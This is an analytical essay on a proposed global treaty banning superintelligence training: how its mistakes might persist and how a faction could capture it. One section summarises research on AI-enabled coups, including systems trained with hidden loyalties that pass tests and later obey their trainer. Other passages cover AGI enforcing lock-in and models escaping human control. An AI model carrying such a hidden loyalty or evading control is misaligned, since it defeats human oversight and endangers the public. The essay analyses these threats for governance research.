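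In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria. Nearly all of them explained why their countries could not take many more, though no world government required them to refuse. The main exception was the Dominican Republic, which offered to take up to 100,000 refugees, but only several hundred ever settled there. Its dictator, Rafael Trujillo, had ordered the massacre of thousands of Haitians the year before and wanted to repair his reputation.

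Closed borders mainly harmed those who had not already left. Hirschman, who also fled Germany in 1933, later wrote that young emigrants like him had "left a severely weakened [Jewish] community behind" (quoted in Heins 2020). He thought buried guilt about this might be the real origin of his work on exit and voice, although he also believed that protest had become useless by then, no matter who stayed.

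Arendt argued that stateless people lacked a "right to have rights", by which she meant membership of a political community that would consider their claims. She did not think a world government would solve this problem, because she thought it quite possible that a highly organised humanity would one day decide by majority vote that it would be better off without some of its members.

A ban on training superintelligence would not take away anybody's citizenship. A researcher wanted in every member state would still be a citizen, with a lawyer and a trial, as long as those states still provided them. Most of the refugees Arendt wrote about, by contrast, had committed no crime. She observed that a stateless person could improve his legal position by committing a small theft, because the courts then had to treat him like any other thief.

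## Whether a regime's mistakes would become permanent

Officials enforcing a global ban on superintelligence could make serious mistakes even if they were honest, competent, sincerely afraid of human extinction and uninterested in power for its own sake. They would be writing rules for a technology that nobody fully understands, and some of the rules would be wrong. How long a wrong rule lasts depends on whether anyone can find the evidence against it and whether the people who find it can change the rule.

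### What the regime could get wrong

The most likely mistake is banning too much, because the MIRI draft deliberately sets low limits. The draft encourages narrow AI for jobs such as drug discovery and driving. But suppose a general model trained with ten times the permitted computation would have been harmless and unusually good at spotting early cancers. People would then die every year because of the ban, and nobody would know which deaths it had caused.

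The regime could also ban too little. Its limits are based on roughly the training methods of 2025, and methods sometimes improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result to about a seventh, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Three more discoveries of that size would let a permitted training run match one that used more than 350 times as much computation with the older methods.

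The members could end the ban too early, or never end it. The draft sets no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, including strong controls on misuse and a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend). They also want experts to agree that alignment methods would work on superintelligence.

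Lifting the ban would require deciding who builds superintelligence and on what terms. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project but don't say who would own it or choose its goals. The research group Forethought has compared projects run by the United Nations, one government, private companies or a coalition of states. One version, the "Intelsat model", would treat the AI as commercial infrastructure and is based on the satellite consortium that the United States and other countries founded in 1964.

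This choice could matter more than any limit on computation. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can. If progress then became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it.

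### What its own reviews could find

Article XIII of the MIRI draft allows the regime's inspectorate to test any model that a member has lawfully trained and declared. These tests mainly guard against banning too little. They should show whether models within the limits are becoming more capable than expected, or whether a new way of prompting has improved an old model. Inspectors could also search the training data for signs that someone is teaching a model to do AI research.

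The tests would reveal much less about whether the regime was banning too much. Nobody may train above the limit, so there would be no test results from beyond it. Ten years of harmless results below 10²⁴ FLOP would suggest that the limit could rise, but not how far. The larger permitted runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so the results would not cover unapproved methods either. The article lets the inspectorate release detailed findings if its Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A finding that the rules were needlessly strict would not obviously qualify.

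If a test uncovered a danger, the regime could act within hours. When waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately lower the limits on training, shrink the largest permitted unmonitored cluster or widen the research ban. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. The draft has no equivalent procedure for loosening a rule, and either government can veto any relaxation.

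This bias makes sense if loose rules could kill everyone, while the harm from strict ones is limited to lost money and some deaths. Over several decades, though, it would tend to make the rules stricter. The veto can also preserve a rule that is too weak, because either government could let an emergency restriction lapse.

Relief from strict rules would more likely come case by case. Article IV lets the inspectorate authorise exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations, even above the prohibited limit. Researchers and companies can also ask it to redraw the boundaries of banned research. Every member state has a representative in the division that handles such requests, which gives small countries some influence they lack elsewhere. A group of hospitals could use this process to request a larger diagnostic model, but someone who thought the whole ban was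 mistaken would have no obvious place to apply.

That person's best opportunity would be a review conference, which the Executive Council must hold every three years and open to all members. The conference assesses whether the agreement is achieving its purposes, so an objection to the purposes themselves would fall slightly outside its remit. Members there can only recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore. Amendments the Council adopts take effect as soon as the Council's own members agree. The ozone treaty, by contrast, lets two-thirds of its members adjust the limits.

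Scher and colleagues think that making the rules hard to amend protects them from short-term pressure to weaken them. They also worry that overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. Giving only two governments a vote helps resist pressure to weaken the rules, but it also means that nobody else can remove a restriction that both governments find convenient.

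A temporary ban can also outlast its original purpose without anyone acting in bad faith. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling, and promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new catch limits. Its scientists devised a cautious way to calculate safe catches, but the members never put it into practice, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest in 1993. By then many governments opposed killing any whales. Lifting the ban takes three-quarters of the votes, and it was still in force four decades after the 1982 vote.

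Norway had formally objected to the ban, so it was not bound by it. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993, using the scientists' method to set its quotas, and the minke whale population it hunts has not collapsed. This was good evidence that limited whaling could be sustainable, but it did not persuade the Commission, because the number of whales was no longer many members' main concern.

### Evidence from a country that does otherwise

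If the rules had bound every state, Norway could not have run its experiment. For most rules, preventing such experiments would be a loss, but a failed test of superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Even if a hold-out built superintelligence and everyone survived, that might be only weak evidence that superintelligence is safe. Suppose the members think it is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that if it is dangerous, each attempt to build it has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. One attempt by a hold-out would then carry a one-in-four chance of extinction (0.5 × 0.5). If everyone survived, the probability that superintelligence is safe would rise only from a half to two-thirds (0.5 ÷ 0.75), leaving a one-in-three chance that it is dangerous.

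On MIRI's premises, then, full coverage gives up little useful evidence on the central question, but much more about what happens between the legal limit and the point of real danger. A non-member might train a somewhat larger model for its hospitals, let its researchers publish freely or run its data centres without inspectors. Any of these could show what members were losing by following the rules. Models above the limit already exist, which shows that some of these experiments are survivable. The regime would forbid them anyway because nobody knows at what point they would stop being survivable.

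Members could try to produce this evidence themselves. Biologists did something similar after the Asilomar conference of 1975, where they agreed on guidelines that prohibited some especially dangerous experiments with spliced genes. American scientists tested one of the feared risks in a high-containment laboratory. They put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The US government loosened its rules in stages from late 1978, partly because of evidence like this.

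The exceptions for safety evaluations would allow comparable experiments with AI, but these would be less reassuring for two reasons. First, the laboratory must be able to contain what it is testing, and MIRI doubts that it could. Second, the officials approving the experiments would be the people whose judgment was in question, and their scientific advisers would all have worked under the same ban. An outsider can pursue an idea that nobody on such a committee takes seriously.

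Without a strong theory of why alignment methods would keep working on more capable systems, officials who accepted MIRI's reasoning might never find sufficient grounds to lift the ban under the proposed conditions, even if every experiment went well. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, but while the ban lasts, researchers can test their methods only on weaker systems. A neighbouring country outside the regime would not solve this, since it could not safely test them on the more capable ones either.

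### How AI could make an institution last

Human institutions change partly because their founders die, the founders' instructions become ambiguous, and their successors want different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could remove these sources of change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how AGI could do this.

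The founders write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and to want to enforce it. They then put the AGI in charge of the police and army, or build police and military robots that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. The robots also stop anyone from building disloyal ones. The founders keep copies of the AGI in several places to protect it from destruction. The working copies may drift from their purpose as they learn, so the founders' heirs can reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to letting American judges call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

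A treaty could work the same way. Two countries could agree to make all their military and police AIs loyal to its text. Each would need to verify the other's systems, which would require a much better understanding of how neural networks work than anyone has now. This may be the most relevant version of the argument for a regime led by the United States and China, because rivalry between the two would no longer guarantee that the rules could change.

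Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, they would have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving the first ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years. To have a good chance of lasting forever, they would need the risk to keep falling. If it halved each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

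The argument depends on whether rulers could keep the risk that low for so long, which requires several things to be true at once. People must be able to align an AGI so reliably that its goals survive years of learning. They must also give it enough control over force to carry out its decisions, and want the arrangement to be permanent. New inventions and natural disasters must not disrupt that arrangement. MacAskill thinks both would become less disruptive as technology approached its limits and AI got better at prediction.

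The institution must also be safe from outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues argued that it could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. MacAskill adds that any worldwide institution, even one without a dictator, could outlast its predecessors because it would face no external competition. A regime with full coverage would face almost none from the start.

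But if the members obeyed their own ban on superintelligence, they would lack the AGI that the rest of the argument requires, because the MIRI draft aims to stop development before anyone creates AGI that could automate AI research. The regime would therefore depend on officials who retire, soldiers who can refuse orders, and successors who grew up with other ideas. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances mainly as older generations die, and suggests that moral progress may work similarly. A regime that obeyed its own ban would not prevent this turnover between generations.

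This protection weakens the longer governments wait to start a ban. The draft focuses on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of dangerous work such as substantially advancing AI research. The draft lets members keep using those models under supervision. If a ban began several years later, its enforcers would have much better models, possibly including some that could do much of the enforcing.

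Some people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about the evidence for it. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky called his own treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues later made a much more careful argument, but nobody has tested its central assumption, that people could align an AGI with a complicated constitution and keep it aligned. If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to do this, an attempt to make an institution permanent would be more likely to leave the AI in control than to preserve the founders' wishes.

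### How permanent treaties end

Treaties of unlimited duration often end. Scher and colleagues cite the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which a new agreement replaced in 1994. The new agreement kept the old rules but set up the World Trade Organization to run them. They also cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer keep to the treaty either.

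GATT's members replaced it because they had agreed on something they preferred. The INF Treaty collapsed although neither side had decided that the missiles were harmless, and an AI ban could easily end the same way. If the United States or China left, nobody could make it dismantle its data centres first, whatever the withdrawal clause required, and the other would probably start racing. A regime that depends on two rivals is unlikely to last forever, but for the same reason it may well end too early. Covering every other country does little to change this while the two remain independent of each other.

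A ban on building something is also easier to reverse than the thing itself. The draft leaves most AI chips intact and doing permitted work. Scher and colleagues considered the case for destroying them but decided that strong verification would probably make this unnecessary. A country might need a decade or more to rebuild after destroying its chips. With the chips intact, members that concluded they had been too strict could start using them for larger projects almost immediately.

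Governments that lifted a thirty-year ban on AI research might find it hard to recover the necessary skills. When American engineers set out to refurbish old nuclear warheads around 2000, they needed a material called Fogbank. The government had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left, so relearning the process took years. A long ban on AI research could cause similar losses, although published papers and code would make the skills easier to recover.

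### Delay and permanent loss

A mistaken delay can do great harm without being permanent. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being over the whole future should accept a delay of more than ten million years if it cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because civilisation could last so long. If it lasted a billion years, a fifty-year delay would take up only one part in twenty million of that time.

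This does not help people who die during the delay. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so about three billion would die in fifty years. If superintelligence would have provided medicine that saved some of them, the ban's mistake would be permanent for those people. Bostrom acknowledged that people who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to hurry. But they also have reason to fear extinction, which would kill everyone alive at the time.

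Full coverage would do most to prolong the mistakes of banning too much and keeping the ban too long, because no country could openly show what the members were missing and the regime would be slow to find these mistakes through its own reviews. They could last for decades and cause a great many deaths. They would still be reversible as long as people ran the regime, somebody preserved the necessary knowledge, and at least one powerful member could change its mind.

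Banning too little or lifting the ban too early could do irreversible harm, whether or not the regime covered every country. Once developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall every copy. If a model escaped human control, tighter rules would come too late. A country outside the regime might have noticed the danger sooner, but it could not undo the harm.

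Full coverage matters most when the members decide who will build superintelligence. Until then, they can rewrite a bad plan. Once the chosen project succeeds, it may have an AI that can enforce its founders' terms, and the ban will have ensured that no other country has anything comparable. Together, these would give the regime what it needs to become permanent.

The members would also have very little time to correct mistakes after building began. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. More than thirty years' worth of change could then happen between one review conference and the next. They note that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted only 31 hours at ten times its actual speed. Governments could not rely on their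 usual method of trying something and fixing what goes wrong a few years later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before rapid progress begins. A long ban would give its members time to do this, which is one of its strongest advantages over a race. But the MIRI draft does not require them to use that time to negotiate who will control superintelligence, or to let the other member states vote on the answer.

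## How a faction could capture a regime that nobody is outside

The cases so far have involved honest officials. Capture happens when a faction takes control of the regime's powers and uses them for its own ends. The faction might be a president and a few advisers, a party leadership, some generals, or the heads of a company whose AI a government has come to depend on. Honest officials may drop a mistaken rule when they see evidence against it, but a faction that benefits from the rule will keep it.

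### A hypothetical path through the MIRI draft

No government has adopted the MIRI draft, and Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to rewrite much of it. The hypothetical capture described below assumes the current text, and most of the steps would be lawful.

Suppose that eight years into the ban a faction controls the American government and reaches an understanding with the Chinese leadership. The roles could also be reversed. Together they hold every vote on the Executive Council. Adding a third government to the Council requires an amendment under Article XIV, which needs their consent. The notes to that article say that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but under the article itself only the Council members' votes count.

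The faction then needs a cooperative Director-General. The Council appoints this official for four years and can recall him, and its members pay the regime's whole regular budget. The United States used similar pressure in 2002 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose treaty was one of the models for the MIRI draft. It paid about 22 per cent of that body's budget and campaigned to remove its head, José Bustani. The members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled a year later that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. Washington had to win over dozens of governments to remove him, whereas under the MIRI draft it would need to win over only one. The draft also mentions no tribunal for staff.

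With their own Director-General in place, the two governments can change what the regime forbids. Under Article II the technical body may modify the scope of "dangerous AI activities", subject to the Council's veto. Article VIII restricts research that leads towards superintelligence and research that would undermine verification. A dishonest official could stretch the second restriction beyond methods of hiding a training run to cover strong encryption, because encryption also hides information from inspectors. The United States restricted cryptography as a military technology until 1996, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for research controls. The other members' representatives on research controls could object, but either founder can veto their decisions, and Article III lets the Director-General disband the division they sit in.

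A faction would gain most by changing the rules to exempt itself. Article IV exceptions can cover any activity that the Director-General considers safe, and an authorised project is not presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. Building superintelligence would still violate Article I, but the Council decides whether a violation has occurred. A founder that preferred to cheat alone might use its military data centres, because Article VII permits lighter inspections of sensitive sites, with less access for foreigners.

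The other members, meanwhile, would have little to hide or bargain with. They must give the regime a register of every large cluster, with locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. They must move their chips into fewer buildings if the technical body asks, and switch them off if it decides it cannot verify their use. The Council may cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, and it may also have a way to disable chips remotely. Each of these powers has a sensible purpose under honest management, but a hostile Council could use them to find and stop most of the computing power that might compete with its own.

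A member that objected, unlike a non-member, could raise a dispute under Article XI, but the Council would rule on it. The Council acts only by consensus, so each founder can block a ruling against itself or a short-notice inspection of its own sites.

Individuals would fare worse. An engineer who revealed a secret training run would qualify for asylum under Article X, but an official who revealed that the founders had lawfully amended the rules to suit themselves would not, because no violation would have occurred. A cryptographer convicted under the new definition of restricted research would have no claim to asylum either. The draft doesn't forbid a member to take her in, but if she kept working, her hosts would be breaking their promise not to host prohibited research.

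Suppose a member sheltered her anyway and restarted its own data centre in protest. A single founder could declare the evidence credible and bomb the building. The other members' promise not to retaliate covers only measured actions that meet the conditions in Article XII, which rule out regime change and annexation. A government could argue that the promise no longer applied, but the Council would judge that argument too. Leaving the regime would not help, since a departing member must first give up its large clusters.

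### Where the path could break

The regime would have inspectors but no soldiers. It would rely on national governments to impose sanctions and carry out airstrikes, and they could refuse. A faction that held only the Director-General's office would control the regime's registers and cameras but could not make governments act. The danger comes from a faction that already controls a founding state, because it would gain that state's veto, its inspectors and its share of the secrets collected from every state.

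The version of the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be harder to capture this way. Five of its council's fifteen members are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A conference in which every member state has one vote elects the other ten to two-year terms. Most decisions take a simple majority, and no member has a veto. A faction would need eight votes to change a training limit if all fifteen members attended, or six at the smallest permitted meeting, of ten. The agency also keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it informs every member. In the MIRI draft, by contrast, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China.

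Scher and colleagues would start with Washington and Beijing because their participation matters most and a small council can change the rules quickly. They may be right that the two governments would never join a body that could outvote them both. But conceding control to them so that they sign also means a faction needs only two governments to capture the regime.

### Seizing a government with AI

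Seizing control of a great power has usually required the cooperation of thousands of people. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet leaders detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation.

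The simplest route is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey him personally. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but these systems wouldn't. The takeover fails if the leader tries it while he still needs many people's help. Foreigners can encourage those people to refuse through broadcasts and phone calls, which cannot persuade a drone to change sides. During the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, Gorbachev, cut off in Crimea, followed events on foreign radio, and foreign leaders telephoned Boris Yeltsin in the besieged Russian parliament.

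A company executive, or a few engineers, could instead build a hidden loyalty into a system before selling it. The system behaves well in tests, the army installs it, and at the chosen moment it obeys the person who trained it. If AI systems were doing most AI research by then, they could pass the loyalty on to their successors. To prevent this, someone who doesn't answer to the developer has to find the loyalty before it is used. Foreign experts could do that if the government let them examine the system, and a foreign country could at least protect itself by buying its AI from another developer.

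Davidson and colleagues also consider a small group with exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. Hardly anything would stop such a group except another group with comparable AI. Outsiders matter most in this scenario, but a regime with full coverage would ensure that no outsider had comparable AI.

If everyone obeys the ban, it is among the best available protections against an AI-enabled coup, because the most dangerous systems will not exist. Existing models might help a plotter, but Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about systems that surpass the best human experts. If one founder cheats and gets away with it, however, the ban will have held back every rival that could have stopped that founder.

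### Why free neighbours weaken a tyranny

Whether a captured regime could last is a separate question. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) tried to explain why the worst governments of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years before foreign armies defeated it. Stalin and Mao died in power, and their successors relaxed the system. In draft extracts posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan recounts that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

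Caplan thought that freer neighbouring countries helped to bring such changes about. Subjects and officials could see that people abroad lived better. A ruler who hid this from them had to close the country to trade and ideas, which made it poorer and weaker than its rivals. Eventually someone at the top decided that the country had to loosen its controls to keep up. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his fear that a single world government, or new technology, could remove this pressure and make totalitarian rule permanent. *Stable totalitarianism* adds that such states have typically fallen through war, resistance or a botched succession. Foreigners can wage war or support a resistance, but a succession can go wrong without them.

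In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In the chapter, he lowers that estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one.

Caplan admitted that these are guesses, and the contrast between them is partly a matter of definition, since a world totalitarian government can hardly exist while the world has nearly two hundred independent countries. The 25 per cent figure is more informative. It means he gave a world government a three in four chance of avoiding lasting tyranny. It also implies that he put the chance of a single world country at no more than one in five, because a higher chance would have pushed his overall estimate above 5 per cent (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05).

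An AI ban with full coverage would not reduce the number of countries, so on a literal reading Caplan's reassuring figure applies. His reasons for it are less reassuring here, because although the ban would leave foreign shops, newspapers and elections for people to envy, it would stop other countries from competing with the founders in the technology most likely to decide who is stronger. The kind of neighbour also matters, since two unfree governments that each controlled half the world would give each other's subjects nothing to envy. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that nobody can "vote with their feet" against a world government, and people living under two such governments would have much the same problem.

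### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse a system that centralises AI chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous. A private company, perhaps working with government agencies, would probably build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If the company could control it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would hold more economic and military power than any state. They argue that the ban would prevent this and give people time to design better institutions. They also say governments could limit abuse by sharing control between countries, defining the regime's powers narrowly and publishing what it does.

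This reply assumes that someone can control superintelligence and that one developer gets far ahead. MIRI itself doubts the first assumption. If nobody can control superintelligence, the race ends in extinction rather than tyranny, so the reply is aimed mostly at readers who are more optimistic about AI than MIRI is. The second assumption matters because if several companies stayed close together, each would limit the others, and governments would have time to step in. If both assumptions hold, though, MIRI has a much stronger argument than its critics. The winners of the race would need fewer willing helpers than any dictator in history, while a faction inside the regime would need the cooperation of two governments and many inspectors, officers and judges.

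The race might produce a tyranny once, within a few years, whereas a faction could capture the regime in any year it exists. Suppose the race has a 50 per cent chance of producing AI that its makers can control and, if they can, a 20 per cent chance that they use it to rule permanently. The race then carries a 10 per cent risk of lasting tyranny. For the ban, suppose it lasts fifty years and a quarter of captures become permanent. If the chance of capture is 2 per cent per decade, the risk of lasting tyranny is about 2.4 per cent (a quarter of 1 − 0.98⁵). It reaches 10 per cent only if the chance of capture is about 10 per cent per decade.

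The ban is the better choice on figures like these unless capture is quite easy. But nobody knows the true figures, and this calculation leaves out the end of the ban, when somebody finally builds superintelligence. If the Council chose the builder in private, between one and ten people might again be in charge. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders could make a solution to the concentration of power a condition of lifting the ban. That would help if the leaders judging the solution did not stand to gain from a bad one.

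### Whether the founders would check each other

The draft's main protection against capture is that its founders distrust each other. Each can veto the other's proposals and runs its own intelligence operation to catch the other cheating. If one founder secretly trained a forbidden model, the other would have a strong reason to expose it and the means to stop it by force. No other member could provide a comparable check, and it would probably work well against a single founder that wanted superintelligence for itself.

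It would work less well if the founders wanted the same thing at somebody else's expense. Britain and Russia had been rivals in Asia for most of a century when they agreed in 1907 to divide Persia into zones of influence, without consulting the Persians. In 1911 Persia's new parliament hired an American, Morgan Shuster, to reform its finances. Russia demanded that Persia dismiss him and hire no more foreigners without Russian and British consent. Britain went along, Russian troops advanced, and the Persian government closed the parliament and sent Shuster home. The two empires still distrusted each other, but they had decided that Persia was not worth a quarrel.

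The pact between Hitler and Stalin in August 1939 had direct consequences for refugees. Margarete Buber-Neumann, a German communist, had moved to Moscow in the 1930s and ended up in a Soviet labour camp. In February 1940 Soviet guards handed her and other German exiles to the Gestapo at a bridge in occupied Poland, and she spent the next five years in Ravensbrück concentration camp. Germany invaded the Soviet Union sixteen months after the handover. Collusion between rivals tends not to last, but even a brief period of it can ruin people who have fled from one to the other.

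A joint secret project to build superintelligence is one of the less likely ways the United States and China might collude. Each would have to trust the other not to seize the result, and both would have to stop believing in the danger that made them sign. It is easier to imagine them trading smaller favours, with one founder ignoring the other's pursuit of exiled scientists in return for help crippling a third country's chip industry. Neither founder would then have a reason to use its veto.

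A faction might instead seize one founder's government against the will of the other. China is already a one-party state, so a seizure there might look from outside like an ordinary change of leadership. In the United States, a president might refuse to leave office and rely on AI systems to keep order. The African Union suspends governments that come to power in coups, as it did with Niger's in 2023. But the MIRI draft has no procedure for suspending a member of the Council, so the new rulers would take over their country's seat.

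If the faction then broke the ban, the other founder would probably act. If it kept the ban and merely jailed its opponents, the other founder would have strong reasons to leave it alone, because on MIRI's premises, driving the United States or China out of the regime could get everyone killed. A dictator with a seat on the Council could threaten to leave whenever foreigners complained about his prisons, and those who sincerely believed in the danger would be the most inclined to give in. Foreign governments would fear his nuclear weapons even without the ban, but the ban would also make them depend on his continued participation.

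### How narrow the ban would stay

Defenders of the draft can point out that it forbids only superintelligence and the work that leads to it. Protective Actions may not serve as a pretext for seizing territory or resources, and whoever carries one out must publicly explain its purpose and say when it will stop. Nothing in the text would help a faction suppress a religion or a trade union.

In 1815, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia formed an alliance with a fairly narrow purpose, which was to uphold the peace settlement and keep Napoleon's family off the French throne. Five years later, at Troppau, Austria, Prussia and Russia announced that they might use force against states where a revolution threatened their neighbours. An Austrian army overthrew a constitutional government in Naples in 1821. Britain objected. Its foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, had written in 1820 that the alliance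 was never meant to be "an Union for the Government of the World".

Castlereagh's objection did not save the constitution in Naples. But Britain had a navy and took no part in the interventions. After a French army crushed Spain's liberals in 1823, thousands of them went into exile, many in London. The reinterpretation succeeded only where its supporters could reach. If Britain had promised in 1815 not to impede the other allies' security measures, and had been too weak to break that promise, the exiles in London would have needed another refuge.

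An AI ban would be harder to stretch than an alliance against revolution, because its central rule is a numerical limit on computation. Anyone can see that a novel or a strike does not involve 10²⁴ operations. The research restrictions and the lists of permitted methods would be easier to stretch, because few people would read or understand them. The Cato Institute argues that voters, who already know little about national politics, would know even less about the politics of a world government. A technical body that edited the definition of restricted research would get even less attention. The draft requires the Council to send proposed amendments to every member, which would make a drastic change public, but it has no such requirement for changes to definitions.

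### Whether a disarmed country could resist

The draft would take AI chips away from non-members but leave them their armies, and a country with nuclear weapons could resist a captured regime for a long time. A small country's chances of resisting would depend on what the faction had built.

If the captors have kept the ban, weak countries retain some of the leverage they have always had. Iceland has no army, yet in 1976 it got Britain to accept most of its terms in a dispute over fishing rights. Its coastguard cut the nets of British trawlers that the Royal Navy was trying to protect, and its government threatened to close the NATO base at Keflavík, which the alliance used to track Soviet submarines. The threat worked because the great powers were competing. If the United States and the Soviet Union had run the North Atlantic together, the base would have been worth much less to either of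 them.

Resistance has a better chance when it comes from people inside the captors' own countries. Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, argues that governments fall when people who hold enough of the local military power coordinate a rebellion, so a totalitarian government tries to stop people from learning what others think. It can control the schools and the news, plant informers, and watch its own officials most closely. A disarmed foreign country can counter this by broadcasting news and giving exiles somewhere to organise. Neither requires advanced chips, but the country must be willing to refuse when the captors tell it to stop.

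Unarmed people have often beaten armed governments. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the major nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They argue that this is partly because soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides when nobody is shooting at them. Some of the gap may exist because people choose nonviolence where the government is already weaker, but defections clearly decided many of these contests.

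A faction whose police and soldiers were AI systems would have few people who could defect. If it also had the only superintelligence, a country without advanced chips probably could not remove it, and even a nuclear arsenal might not deter it for long. Outsiders would have their best chance after the faction took power but before it finished building these systems, while it still needed engineers, inspectors and soldiers who could refuse or leave. That period might last years if the ban had kept AI research far behind, or a few months if the faction had started work in secret.

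## Weighing the danger of one hold-out against the danger of permanence

A coalition enforcing an AI ban has to decide what to do about the last few states that refuse it. If it leaves them alone, one project could cause a catastrophe, but forcing them to comply would remove the outsiders who might one day correct the coalition's own mistakes. A small model can illustrate what the decision depends on, although its numbers are invented except where a source is named. It compares a ban that tolerates some hold-outs with the same ban applied to every state. It leaves out an unrestrained race between the great powers, which both versions of the ban are meant to prevent.

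### How long a mistake lasts

Suppose members correct a given mistake at a rate of *i* a year, and outsiders cause it to be corrected at a rate of *x* a year. If the rates are constant and independent, the mistake lasts 1/(*i* + *x*) years on average. With *i* at 0.02 and *x* at 0.08, the average is 10 years. Without the outsiders, it is 50 years, and the chance that the mistake lasts more than 50 years rises from under 1 per cent to about 37 per cent.

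The loss depends on how much of the correction came from outsiders. If the two rates were swapped, removing the outsiders would lengthen the average mistake only from 10 years to 12.5. Even a little outside influence shortens mistakes considerably. At the original inside rate, raising *x* from zero to 0.02 cuts the average from 50 years to 25, while raising it from 0.06 to 0.08 cuts it only from 12.5 years to 10.

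Nobody has measured either rate for an international regime, and both clearly vary with the rule. Members of the ozone treaty tightened its limits within three years, while coca leaf has kept its classification since 1961. Outsiders seem to have mattered a great deal in ending the worst governments. 80,000 Hours lists Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge among the regimes that fell to foreign armies. All four had attacked other countries, though, so they are poor evidence about a tyranny that doesn't. Caplan asked on Econlib in 2005 whether totalitarian governments had been short-lived by nature or by accident. If it was by nature, *i* is high and losing *x* is less dangerous.

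The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect *i* to fall as a regime ages. In his Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, he contrasts systems that keep improving, such as industries with many competing firms, with systems that decay, such as large software projects and bodies of law. As programmers add features to software, its parts come to depend on one another and each further change takes more work, until someone has to replace the whole system. Hanson suspects that global governance may decay in a similar way. If inside correction slowed from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent, the average mistake in a regime without outsiders would last a century.

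Decay can also bring down the regime and so end its mistakes. Hanson cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. But most of those states had neighbours who could invade them, so *i* is hard to separate from *x* in the results.

Hanson also observes that national policies on pandemics, medicine, nuclear power and aviation already converge, because officials around the world belong to one community and are reluctant to depart from its consensus. If he is right, *x* is lower today than the number of independent countries suggests, and full coverage would reduce it by less.

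### When full coverage is worth having

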